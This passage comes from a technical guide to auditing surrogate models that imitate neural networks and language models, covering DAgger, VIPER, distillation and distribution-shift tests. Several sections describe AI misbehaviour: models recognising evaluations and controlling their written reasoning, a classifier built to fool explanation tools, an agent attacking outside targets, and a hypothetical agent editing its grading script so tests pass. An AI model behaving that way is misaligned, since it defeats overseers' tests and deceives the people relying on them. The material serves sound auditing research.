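| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 475.5 | 10,000 |

*Figures for a surrogate that slips on 1% of steps.*

The limit isn't useful even at fairly low error rates. At 1% error, it allows a disagreement at every step of a 100-step run. To guarantee no more than one expected disagreement in 100 steps, an engineer would need an error rate of one in 10,000 on the model's states.

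Most surrogates do much better than the one on the alternating sequence, where nothing in the input shows that the surrogate is out of phase. A tree playing Pong receives the ball's position as input, so if it moves one step late it can often catch up. In the market simulator described earlier, running the surrogate on its own history within a day lowered its balanced accuracy by only about six points. But a teacher-forced test can't show whether a surrogate recovers from its mistakes, because those mistakes never affect its later inputs. Training methods such as Ross and colleagues' DAgger therefore collect the model's outputs in states that the surrogate reaches.

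### Counting rollouts instead of steps

The quadratic limit comes partly from counting errors one step at a time. Foster and colleagues get much better guarantees by looking at whole rollouts, and part of their argument is directly useful for testing.

Consider a model and a surrogate that both always choose the same action in the same state. Until they first disagree, they produce identical rollouts, provided that chance events in the environment fall the same way. The fraction of games with at least one disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them plays. An engineer can measure it from the model's logs and use it for the surrogate. Games without a disagreement earn both systems the same reward. If the total reward for a game lies between 0 and R, the surrogate can lose at most R in each of the others, so

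average reward lost by using the surrogate ≤ R × (fraction of games with at least one disagreement).

The same disagreement rate per step can give very different limits on the average loss per game. Suppose games last 100 steps, each step can earn a reward of up to 1, and the surrogate disagrees with the model in 1% of states. If all the disagreements fall in one game out of every hundred, the average loss is at most 1. If every game contains exactly one disagreement, the limit is 100, which is uninformative because that is the most a game can earn. The overall percentage is the same in both cases, so it helps to record which game each disagreement came from.

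The main result in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* is about training. The surrogate learns only from recorded rollouts of the model, a method known as behaviour cloning, and its training minimises the logarithmic loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the surrogate gives to each recorded action, added up over all the steps. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the training is really fitting the probability of each rollout as a whole. If the builder chooses among N candidate surrogates and has n recorded games, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

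average reward lost ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n.

The bound on the loss, as a fraction of R, doesn't depend on how long the game lasts. With a million candidates, 10,000 recorded games and δ = 5%, the loss is at most 1.4% of R.

The guarantee requires one of the candidates to reproduce the model exactly. The surrogate should use the same parameters at every step, as neural networks normally do, because otherwise the number of candidates grows with the length of the game. R must not grow with length either. If every step can earn a reward, R and the guarantee are both proportional to T, which is still better than T². The formula also requires a deterministic model. If the model acts at random, the loss in general shrinks only with the square root of the number of games, and when every step can earn a reward, the number of games needed can grow with the square of their length.

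The first condition is hard for surrogates to meet, since a small decision tree can hardly ever reproduce a large network exactly. Foster and colleagues extend their results to candidates that only approximate the model, but they leave a thorough study of that case to others. They also confirm that the old inequality can't be improved if only the error rate per step is known. Their result is therefore a good reason to train with logarithmic loss and to score whole games, but a much weaker reason to trust a surrogate because it scored 99% on the model's states.

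Their experiments support the theory in the settings they tried. They trained copies of a simulated walking robot and of a network that plays the Atari game BeamRider, and varied the length of the task. As the task got longer, the loss relative to the available reward stayed flat for the robot and fell slightly for the game. In simplified tests on text generation, the loss was largely independent of length, but the results were less clear.

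Counting the rollouts that contain a disagreement works less well for a language model that samples its words, because even a perfect copy will disagree with it somewhere in nearly every long rollout. For such models, Foster and colleagues compare the probabilities that the two systems assign to whole rollouts, which requires access to those probabilities.

### Checking that test states resemble deployment

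So far the model's states have come from the setting where people use it. Engineers often collect them in a test environment instead and hope it resembles that setting. They can check the resemblance with a classifier.

The engineer takes equal numbers of states from the test runs and from deployment, labels each with its origin, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does no better than guessing on new states, the two sets look alike to it. Seita, Gopal and colleagues (2021), in *DCUR*, turn its accuracy into a score:

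overlap = 2 × (1 − accuracy).

The overlap score is 1 when accuracy is 50% and 0 when accuracy is perfect. The study used this score on simulated robots to compare the states a student reached with those in its teacher's training records, taking up to 50,000 states from each. Students whose states overlapped more with the teacher's generally performed better. The same calculation works for any two collections of states.

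In the two Pong distributions from earlier, the ball is close to the paddle in 98% of states from the network's games and 20% of states from random placement. A classifier that labels every close ball "network" and every distant ball "random" is right on 98% of the first set and 80% of the second. Its accuracy is 89%, and the overlap is twice its error rate, 2 × 0.11 = 0.22. This equals one minus the total variation distance of 0.78, because with equal numbers from each side, the best possible classifier always has an accuracy of one half plus half the total variation distance.

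An actual classifier may be worse than the best possible one, which makes the measured overlap too high. A low overlap is therefore good evidence that the two sets differ, but a high overlap may only mean that the classifier missed the difference. Suppose 1% of deployment states contain a feature that never occurs in testing, and the sets are otherwise identical. Even the best possible classifier reaches only 50.5% accuracy, for an overlap of 0.99. On 10,000 held-out states, chance alone moves the accuracy by about half a percentage point, so the engineer couldn't distinguish this result from no difference. The check would then miss the feature even if it triggered a hidden behaviour.

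A low score also needs interpretation, because the classifier might be relying on, for example, a date in the logs that has no effect on either system. It helps to find out which features the classifier uses, remove them from the states, and see whether the model and the surrogate behave any differently.

### Models that recognise a test

A system under test can exploit the same differences. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues showed this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP explain a single prediction by making altered copies of the input and observing how the output changes. LIME then fits a simple local surrogate to the results. The altered copies often combine features in ways that real records don't. The researchers trained a detector to spot them and built it into a classifier that predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. The classifier used only race on real records and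 an irrelevant feature on altered copies. LIME's explanations pointed to the irrelevant feature because its surrogates were fitted to the classifier's outputs on the altered copies.

Slack and colleagues had to build the detector, but current language models can often detect tests without one. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, ran GPT-6 Astra in six simulated environments before its release. According to OpenAI, Astra's written reasoning contained references to being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at maximum effort. The figure for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at high effort. Apollo also had little time for testing, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

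The rate hasn't risen steadily across models. Forkast reported that in an earlier round of tests by Apollo, it was 43% for a version of GPT-5.5 and 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 has scored both 43% and 27.7%, which suggests that the rate depends a good deal on the tests and the version. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, covers the next model in the series. According to its opening summary, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz infers that later Astra models will always be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes course. Two models are weak evidence for "always", but a tester should plan for awareness to be common.

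These rates count only what a model writes down. OpenAI also tested how well models can control the wording of their reasoning when told to, for instance by avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was roughly 1,000 tokens long, GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. In one example, Astra was told to think about something else, and it described sunlight on a desk but still answered the question correctly. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't noticed one.

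When a language model recognises a test, this also changes the states it reaches. Once it has written "this may be an evaluation" in its reasoning, that sentence is part of every later state in the rollout, so two runs with identical prompts can diverge from that point. A surrogate trained and tested on runs where the model writes such a sentence could match it perfectly on those runs and still copy only how it behaves when it expects to be watched.

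Replaying real conversations makes a test harder, but not impossible, to recognise. In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Some of the increase may come from the simulated tools, and some from the change of model, since a mixture of other models produced the original traffic. OpenAI considers it more informative to show GPT-5.6 Sol the original and replayed versions of a task side by side and ask which is real. Sol picked Astra's replayed version 42.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The overlap formula doesn't apply to this figure because the judge saw matched pairs. OpenAI also found that reasoning about grading, rewards or monitoring was almost equally common in the simulation and in production.

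This is fairly encouraging, but the judge was an older and weaker model than the one under test, and Astra may notice clues that Sol misses. OpenAI also repeated its comparison without the tasks on which either model had mentioned being evaluated. Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on the remaining tasks, compared with 53% fewer on all tasks. Stated awareness of being evaluated therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, though unstated awareness could.

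Small differences in wording can matter as much as realism. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to get malicious code into someone else's open-source project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500. If users don't mention the internet but testers explicitly rule it out, attacks will be about one thirtieth as frequent in testing as in use, and a surrogate that never attacks anyone will appear to match Astra almost perfectly.

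A tester collecting states from a language model should prefer logs of ordinary use to scenarios written for the test, and should keep the users' own instructions and real tool output wherever that is safe. If the tester has to simulate the tools, the judge that checks their realism should be at least as capable as the model. The tester should also report agreement between the surrogate and the model separately for rollouts in which the model mentions being tested and those in which it doesn't.

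Throwing the first group away would be a mistake. The UK AI Security Institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped their instructions. A surrogate meant to predict the deployed model also has to be right about cases where the model acts on a false belief that it is in a test. Logs of real use contain those cases at their true frequency, but an engineer can collect those logs only once the model is acting on real systems.

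## Testing on states the surrogate reaches

An engineer can also collect test states by letting the surrogate act and checking at each step what the model would have done. For language models, this takes fairly little compute, because once the surrogate has written a response, the model can compute its own probabilities for every token in a single pass, without generating any text. If the surrogate uses tools, its commands really run, so the engineer should confine it to an isolated computer where mistakes do no harm.

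If the model and the surrogate are both deterministic, their games are identical until they first disagree, as Foster and colleagues showed. Compared with testing on the model's states, testing on the surrogate's states therefore adds information only about what happens after that point. It shows whether the surrogate returns to familiar states or goes on to make more mistakes.

### How DAgger works

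DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) uses the same kind of query to train a surrogate. In its simplest form, the method of Ross and colleagues has five steps:

1. The model plays, and the engineer records each state with the model's action.
2. The engineer trains a surrogate on these records.
3. The surrogate plays. For each state it reaches, the engineer records the action the model would have taken there.
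4. The engineer adds the new records to the old ones and trains a new surrogate on all of them.
5. After repeating steps 3 and 4 for a number of rounds (20 in the original experiments), the engineer keeps the surrogate that did best in validation.

Ross and colleagues tried this on a racing game, Super Tux Kart. A simple controller steered using small images of the screen, and a person supplied the correct steering. A controller trained only on the person's laps kept falling off the track. Recording more laps didn't help, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with about 1,000 examples per round, the controller no longer fell off.

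In Super Mario Bros., the surrogate trained only on the expert's games often got stuck against obstacles. The expert was a planning program that always jumped from a distance, so its games didn't show what to do right next to an obstacle. A test on the expert's states would have missed the problem for the same reason.

If Mario gets stuck at one obstacle for most of a game, most of the recorded states are copies of a single position, and one missing skill can count as hundreds of disagreements. An optional setting in DAgger reduces this repetition by letting the model make some of the moves in early rounds. With it, Mario travelled slightly further on average, 3,030 units instead of 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long. A tester can't let the model make moves without changing the states under test, but can report how many separate runs contain a disagreement.

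The final surrogate also needs a fresh test. DAgger's accumulated records come from the model and all the earlier surrogates, and the final surrogate may have trained on them. The engineer has to run the final surrogate from new starting points and query the model on the states it reaches. If the engineer used validation games to choose which surrogate to keep, the final test should use different games.

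### The guarantee and the recovery constant

Suppose the surrogate disagrees with the model in a fraction ε of the states that the surrogate itself reaches over T steps. Suppose also that a single wrong action, with the model in control from then on, adds at most u to the total cost. Ross and colleagues prove that

expected cost of running the surrogate ≤ expected cost of running the model + u × T × ε.

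The proof uses runs in which the surrogate makes the first few moves and the model makes the rest. The run is entirely the model's if the surrogate makes no moves, and entirely the surrogate's if it makes all T. Handing over one step later changes the result only if the two systems disagree at that step, and then it adds at most u. Over all T steps, the chances of disagreement add up to T × ε, which gives the formula.

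The recovery constant u is small if the model can quickly repair the surrogate's mistakes. In a 200-step task with a disagreement rate of 0.1%, the surrogate's total reward is at most 1 lower than the model's if u is 5. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, u can be as large as 200, which raises the limit to 40. The quadratic bound gives the same limit for a 0.1% disagreement rate on the model's states. Bastani and colleagues give the example of balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the surrogate loses all later reward once the pole falls.

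This inequality holds for any surrogate, however the engineer built it, so a tester who has measured ε and can bound u can use it directly. DAgger's own guarantee is about how small ε can get. With enough games per round, and a number of rounds roughly proportional to T, at least one of the surrogates does nearly as well on the states it reaches as the best surrogate of its type could do on the states from all the rounds. If surrogates of that type are too simple to copy the model, even the best one may do badly. The proof also requires a strongly convex training loss, which decision trees lack, so DAgger is a sensible procedure for trees but has no guarantee there.

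### The comparison on 1,000 grid worlds

In *Distilling Policy Distillation* (2019), Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much the source of the training states matters. They generated 1,000 random 20-by-20 grids with walls, rewards and squares that end the game, and trained a model on each. They then trained surrogates to match the model's action probabilities on states from three sources: the model's games, the surrogate's own games, and games played with random moves.

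Surrogates trained on their own games reached the model's full performance in about a third as many training steps as surrogates trained on the model's games, and about a tenth as many as surrogates trained on random play. They also matched the model better on states they reached themselves and on states reached by random moves. Surrogates trained on the model's games matched it better only on states from those games.

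The advantage of surrogate-driven training disappeared as the model's actions became more random. Czarnecki and colleagues call scoring the surrogate on the model's games "an artificial scenario, which is rarely encountered in practice". That is reasonable if the surrogate will later act or train by itself, as theirs would. But an auditor who uses a surrogate to predict a deployed model is in the scenario they call artificial, and on this evidence should train the surrogate on the model's states.

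The grids are also an easy case because each surrogate stored a separate answer for every square, so learning about one square couldn't make its answer for another worse. The researchers prove that such a surrogate eventually copies the model in every reachable state if it always gives every action some probability. A small tree uses the same few branches for all the states, so improving it on the states it reaches may make it worse on the states the model reaches.

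A high reward doesn't guarantee a faithful copy either. In another experiment, the researchers introduced errors into the model by changing its preferred action in a quarter of the states it visited. Surrogates that copied it closely first gained reward, then slowly lost it as they learned to reproduce the errors too. An engineer who wants a faithful copy should therefore use agreement, not reward, to choose among DAgger's surrogates.

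### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

In Pong, a wrong move costs little while the ball is near the top of the court, but can end the game when the ball is about to land. Bastani and colleagues' VIPER extends DAgger to take this into account. It uses the model's Q-function, written Q(s, a), which gives the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s and then following the model. Each state gets the weight

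w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the reward expected if the model chooses the action, and the minimum is over all available actions. The weight is the cost of the worst possible move in that state.

In each round, VIPER draws a new training set from the accumulated records, choosing each state with probability proportional to its weight, and fits a tree to it. Suppose the worst move scores 0.1 points less than the best move in 99 recorded states and 10 points less in one other. The 99 states have a total weight of 9.9 and the other state has a weight of 10, so that one state makes up about half of the new training set.

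Bastani and colleagues also construct a case in which counting mistakes favours the wrong surrogate. In a version with numbers filled in, a player starts at square 0 in a row of squares numbered from −10 to 10. Going down from square −9 wins 33 points, reaching square 10 wins 32.5, and walking off the left end wins nothing. The model goes left to square −9 and then down.

| Surrogate | Disagreements with the model | Reward |
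|---|---|---|
| Always goes left | 1 in 11 moves | 0 |
| Always goes right | 10 in 11 moves | 32.5 |

The surrogate that always goes left makes one mistake, at square −9, and loses everything. The one that always goes right makes ten mistakes, but only the last, the step onto square 10, lowers its score, by half a point. After each of the first nine, the model could still turn round and collect the larger prize.

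A tester can use the same idea to score a surrogate. For each state in the surrogate's games, the tester calculates V(s) − Q(s, a), where a is the action the surrogate took, and adds up the results. Bastani and colleagues prove that the average total per game equals the reward lost by using the surrogate, provided the values are correct. This score works well for choosing a replacement for the model, but it is a poor measure of how faithfully a surrogate copies the model, since a surrogate that walks in the opposite direction from the model gets the better score.

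VIPER's trees were small enough to verify. For the toy version of Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes (questions and answers) that played perfectly in test games. But a solver found that when the ball starts near the edge of the court, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. After the researchers added a rule to the tree, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. Making the paddle longer also fixed the fault. The original network didn't have this fault, although the researchers couldn't rule out other faults in it. Test games played by the surrogate can therefore miss its faults.

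The other proofs were more limited. A three-node tree for the pole-balancing task provably keeps the pole up for the first ten steps, under a simplified version of the physics. Another tree, copied from a different controller, provably brings the pole back upright from small deviations. For the Atari version of Pong, the researchers calculated how far the inputs could shift before a 769-node tree changed its action. The calculation took under three seconds for each of five states. A verification tool for neural networks took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the same states, and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. All these proofs are about the trees, and applying them to the networks would need the argument discussed earlier.

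### Doubts about the weights

Bastani and colleagues found that plain DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly, about ten times as many as VIPER. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found no such benefit from the weights. Their tool, INTERPRETER, turns game-playing networks into short Python programs. They ran it with and without the weights, and on simple control tasks both versions reduced the weighted loss about equally. On Atari Pong, trees of the same size played about equally well on average.

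Kohler and colleagues suggest three differences from the original experiment as possible reasons for their different result. A question in their trees could compare two quantities, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle. They limited the number of answers in a tree instead of its depth. Their Pong network also had no Q-function, so they used the logarithm of its action probabilities, as Bastani and colleagues recommend in such cases. It is still fair to conclude that the weights don't reliably help.

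The logarithm is a questionable substitute because it measures the model's confidence, not how much the choice of action matters. If V(s) is the value of the model's most probable action, the weight is the logarithm of the ratio of the highest action probability to the lowest. A state with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 gets a weight of about 4.6, even if the choice is trivial. A state with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 gets a weight of about 0.3, even if one of the actions is to deceive the user.

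True Q-values have a similar problem, because they measure expected reward and not the harm the model's developers care about. Suppose that in some state a model can copy customer data to an outside server, but none of its actions there has much effect on its reward. The state's weight is then close to zero, so VIPER will rarely include it in a training set, and a disagreement there will barely affect a weighted score. A tester looking for misbehaviour should set the state weights independently of the model and also report the unweighted disagreement rate.

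Even with sensible costs, the surrogate's games may not contain the states that would distinguish two rules. One of INTERPRETER's Pong programs used the opponent's height in one of its six tests, where the ball's height would have made more sense. The two heights are 99.9% correlated in normal play. Replacing the opponent's height with the ball's made no difference in normal play, but it prevented a loss of performance in a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball.

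### When the surrogate leads the model into unfamiliar states

The surrogate can also reach states in which the model's answers are less reliable. The evidence comes from on-policy distillation, which applies DAgger's idea to language models. The surrogate writes a response, the larger model assigns a probability to each token, and training brings the surrogate's probabilities closer to the model's. Each round of training therefore tests how well the two agree on the surrogate's states.

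Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, had a surrogate with 1.5 billion parameters begin solutions to competition mathematics problems and a model with 32 billion finish them. The model reached the right answer less often as the surrogate's part grew longer. The probability it gave to its most likely next token also fell, but stayed much higher when the model was continuing its own text. In a curve fitted to the results, the main drop came at around 7,400 tokens.

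These hand-over runs also appear in the proof of DAgger's inequality. They suggest that the model often can't recover after several thousand tokens of the surrogate's reasoning. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, which may explain part of the fall in accuracy.

*ADWIN* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also found that the model's predictions became more spread out at later positions in 2,048 responses written by a surrogate. *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in a simple navigation task, where the model and the surrogate had learned to walk to different targets. The model's guidance was reliable near its own route and became noisier further away.

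A tester comparing early and late parts of a response has to allow for changes in how consistent the model is with itself. Two runs of the model agree on a token at least 81% of the time if the model gives one token a probability of 0.9, but only 20% of the time if it spreads its probability evenly over five tokens. Agreement between surrogate and model may therefore fall late in a response only because the model has become less consistent. Measuring the re-sampling level (how often two runs of the model agree) at each position would show how much of the fall this explains.

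Training can often skip the late part of a response. Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates on only the first tenth of the maximum response length. In one pair of models, average accuracy on mathematics problems was 53.3%, compared with 54.8% when training on full responses. In another pair, it was 74.1%, compared with 73.0%. Testing still has to include the late part, because a surrogate running in the model's place will have to write it too.

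### Agreement on bad text

Sometimes the model agrees with the surrogate because the surrogate has gone wrong. In *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation*, Xin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a "low-KL agreement trap". After the surrogate makes an early reasoning error or starts to repeat itself, both systems predict a plausible continuation of the flawed text, and the divergence between them can stay low for a long stretch. More than 60% of the responses the researchers sampled contained an extended stretch of low divergence. Some of these may not be traps, since two systems also agree while following a correct argument. The researchers also derived the cutoff for "low" from the responses themselves.

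The surrogate and the larger model agree most closely when the text repeats. *Mismatch Matters* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows a response in which the surrogate wrote "You are a helpful assistant." over and over. The two systems' most likely next tokens matched 100% of the time, and the median divergence fell to 0.0004. In tests on other loops, sixteen repetitions reduced the divergence by a factor of 63. When the researchers had the larger model continue such loops, it kept repeating in 93% of cases. On a fixed set of prompts, the share of repetitive responses rose from 16.8% before distillation to 48.4% after.

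This agreement is real in a narrow sense, because the model would do the same thing in the same state, but it is no evidence that the model would ever reach that state. Suppose a surrogate writes 500 tokens of a solution, matching the model on 80% of them, and then repeats one sentence for 4,500 tokens with perfect agreement. Its overall agreement is 98%, mostly from text the model would never have written.

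Ordinary wrong answers cause the same problem. In *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation*, Ma (2026) collected 1,024 solutions to mathematics problems from an 8-billion-parameter surrogate and compared its token probabilities with those of a 32-billion-parameter model. Ma counted a token as low-divergence if the surrogate's probability for it was between about 0.6 and 1.8 times the larger model's, then sorted the tokens by whether their solution reached the right answer. A second test used only problems that the larger model had solved in all four of its attempts.

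| Tokens | All problems | Problems the larger model solved four times out of four |
|---|---|---|
| Low divergence, right answer | 24.58% | 79.43% |
| High divergence, right answer | 1.61% | 4.66% |
| Low divergence, wrong answer | 67.84% | 14.76% |
| High divergence, wrong answer | 5.96% | 1.16% |

In the table, divergence barely helps to tell right answers from wrong ones. Of the low-divergence tokens, 26.6% came from right answers, compared with 21.3% of the high-divergence ones. Although 67.84% of all tokens had low divergence and belonged to wrong answers, this doesn't show that agreement goes together with failure. Overall, 92.4% of tokens had low divergence and 73.8% belonged to wrong answers, so about 68.2% would have both properties if the two were unrelated.

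Many of the failures on the full set of problems also don't show that the surrogate is a poor copy, because the larger model would often have failed too. The larger model was right in only 38% of its own attempts, and the surrogate in 36%. The problems that the larger model solved every time are more informative. The surrogate still got about 13% of its answers to those problems wrong, even though about 93% of the tokens in those wrong answers had low divergence.

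A single early error can cause this, because every later token can follow sensibly from it. A tester should therefore compare finished results as well as single steps, for example by checking whether the surrogate's program passes the same tests as the model's. Reporting agreement on repeated text separately stops a long loop from dominating the average. To find where a run went wrong, the tester can hand control to the model at several points, as Liu and colleagues did, and see from which points the model still succeeds.

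### A branch that only the model enters

The surrogate may also never reach some states that the model does, which is more dangerous for an auditor than the previous case, where the surrogate reached states the model would not. Suppose a coding agent works on tasks that take 40 steps each. In one run out of 1,000, after a test fails, the model opens the script that grades its work. After reading the script, the model always edits it so that every test passes. The surrogate never opens the script, but it behaves identically to the model in every other state it reaches.

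An engineer runs each system 10,000 times. In the surrogate's runs, the engineer also samples the model's choice at every step without carrying it out.

| | Surrogate in control | Model in control |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Runs in which the script is opened | 0 | about 10 |
| Runs in which the script is edited | 0 | about 10 |

When the surrogate is in control, about ten of the model's sampled choices will be to open the script. That is a disagreement rate of 0.0025%, and each disagreement looks harmless because reading a file is a normal part of the job. The surrogate then does something else, so the run never reaches a state where the model could edit the script. Even ten million runs of the surrogate would contain no edits.

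Comparing probabilities instead of sampled choices helps only a little. If the surrogate gives opening the script a probability of one in a million, the usual KL divergence, which averages over the model's choices, is about 0.006 at that step. On-policy distillation normally averages over the surrogate's choices, which gives about 0.001. Either number is easy to overlook in an average over 40 steps.

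Yu and colleagues found that surrogates rarely sample some of the tokens the larger model prefers. Among the tokens they classed as preferred by the model but underrated by the surrogate, 95.5% had less than a 1% chance of appearing in four responses from the surrogate. An action that the model itself takes only once in 1,000 runs is likely to be even rarer in the surrogate's responses.

An engineer who can see the model's probabilities can partly fix this problem. At each state in the surrogate's runs, the engineer lists the actions that the model is much more likely to take than the surrogate, forces each one in turn and lets the model continue. In the example, forcing the model to open the script once would reveal the edit. But a language model gives small probabilities to thousands of tokens at every step, so the engineer can follow only a few of these branches. The surrogate also might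 not reach the state where a branch begins if it left the model's path earlier.

### Which claims this test supports

The missing branch doesn't matter if the company replaces the model with the surrogate, because nobody will encounter the edited script. But if the company keeps the model and uses the surrogate to forecast its behaviour, the tester also needs runs of the model to find out what the forecasts miss.

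Agreement on the states the surrogate reaches is very weak evidence that the model has no hidden misbehaviour, because a surrogate that hasn't learned the misbehaviour will tend not to reach the states in which the model would show it.

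## Testing on inputs unlike those used to build the surrogate

A tester can write an unusual input directly, such as a much longer document, a program in another language or a question full of typing errors, without waiting for either system to reach an unusual state. Testing on familiar data can't replace this, because the coverage ratio is infinite for any input that the familiar data could not contain. Many surrogates also depend on a sample of data in a way that makes them likely to fail outside it.

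### How fitting to a sample loses information

A language model represents each position in a text as a long list of numbers. One way to build a simpler surrogate is to collect these lists for a sample of inputs, find the few directions along which they vary most, and discard the rest. Suppose each list holds two numbers. In the sample, the first has a variance of 99 and the second a variance of 1, so a surrogate that keeps only the first preserves 99% of the variation. If a new kind of input raises the variance of the second number to 99, the same surrogate preserves only 50%. Variance is also a poor guide to how much a direction affects the model's output. If the output depends on whether the second number is positive, the surrogate has discarded information that affects the output even on the sample.

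Clustering replaces each list with the average of the most similar group in the sample, even when the list is unlike any in the sample. Sparse features, such as the transcoder units described earlier, are directions trained so that a few at a time add up to approximately the right numbers. Training minimises the average error over the sample, and a feature that the sample rarely needs does little to reduce that error.

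### The bracket experiment

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested how well such simplifications match the original model on new kinds of input. They trained small language models on strings of balanced brackets, such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket. The researchers scored only closing brackets at least ten positions after their opening brackets.

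The models had two layers. The first computed how deeply nested each position was, and an attention head in the second used this to find the matching bracket. An attention head compares a list of numbers at the current position (the query) with lists at earlier positions (the keys) and takes most of its information from the best matches. Friedman and colleagues simplified this head in three alternative ways. They kept only the leading directions of the keys and queries, replaced each key and query with the nearest cluster centre, or made the head take all its information from the single best match, which they call one-hot attention. They computed the directions and clusters for the first two methods from 1,000 training strings, and the third needed no data.

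They measured how often the original and simplified models predicted the same bracket. They also compared the two models' attention patterns using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the patterns are identical. The test strings differed from the training strings either in depth or in structure, meaning the order of opening and closing brackets regardless of type. For example, ([])[] and {()}() have the same structure.

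| Test strings | Accuracy of the original | Agreement when keeping four directions | Agreement with one-hot attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar structures | Perfect | Nearly 100% | High |
| New structures | Nearly perfect | Clearly lower | High |
| Nesting deeper than ten | About 75% | Clearly lower | Lower |

The familiar structures are an unusually easy baseline, though, because the longest string among them has 30 symbols, while training strings could have up to 512. When the researchers drew fresh strings from the training distribution, nearly all had new structures, and the results were almost identical to those on long strings with new structures. The simplified models therefore deviated even on ordinary new data, and a tester who used only the familiar structures would have overrated them for such data.

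Depth separately affected how closely the simplified model matched the original. With eight directions, the simplified model made much the same mistakes as the original at the depths seen in training, often picking a bracket two levels too high or too low. Beyond ten levels their mistakes differed, and the simplified model did badly in some cases at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled well. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the leading directions capture coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and miss finer differences between depths.

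One-hot attention erred in the other direction, predicting slightly more brackets correctly than the original did on the deeper strings. At these depths, the original sometimes gives the right bracket the most attention but gives too much to the others, and one-hot attention removes the excess. An engineer who studied the one-hot version would overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting.

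### Which shifts mattered in computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on somewhat larger models that predict the next character of a computer program. They trained these models on Java functions with brackets nested at most three deep, simplified one attention head at a time, and compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's on characters that the original got right. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Deeper nesting in Java made no discernible difference, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to the right bracket.

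The gap was small when predicting spaces and Java's reserved words, which a model can often guess from the nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function. One head seemed to specialise in copying earlier words. When the researchers reduced its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages.

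In a third task, the models translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. Agreement held up on new combinations with the verb "jump", which appeared only by itself in the training data, but fell slightly on longer examples. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the gaps may differ in size for large models. Friedman and colleagues simplified only one part of a model at a time, and they note that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger gaps.

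### A surrogate for house prices

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found that a shift in one direction reduced agreement while a shift in the opposite direction did not. Eshbaugh trained a small network on Californian housing data and fitted a linear surrogate, which predicts from a weighted sum of the inputs, to the network's outputs. The training data covered the middle 80% of incomes. The measure of fidelity was

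fidelity = 1 − (mean squared gap between network and surrogate) / (variance of the network's outputs).

| Incomes | Fidelity | Surrogate's prediction error minus the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | About 0.65 | +0.199 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | +0.128 |
| Highest 10% | About 0.65 | −0.086 |

Among the highest incomes, the surrogate matched the network as closely as before. But the shift to these incomes made the network less accurate, and the surrogate now predicted prices better than the network did.

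Eshbaugh attributes the low score among the lowest incomes to the network behaving less linearly there. The score could also be low because the network's outputs vary less among poorer areas, as they may well do. If the mean squared gap between the surrogate and the network is 0.07 and the network's outputs have a variance of 0.2, fidelity is 0.65. If the gap stays at 0.07 and the variance halves to 0.1, fidelity falls to 0.30, although the surrogate is as close to the network as before. A tester who uses this measure should report the gap next to the score.

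### Sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar text

A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a model's activations from a small number of features. Because it copies the model's internal state rather than its behaviour, a large reconstruction error can signal a disagreement in behaviour but doesn't measure it.

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied how this error changes as text becomes less familiar. They trained a small language model, and autoencoders for each of its layers, on simple stories without typos. Then they added typos to a growing share of the words. The number of active features rose almost linearly, and with a typo in every word, nearly 30% more features were active in the sixth layer. Reconstruction error also grew.

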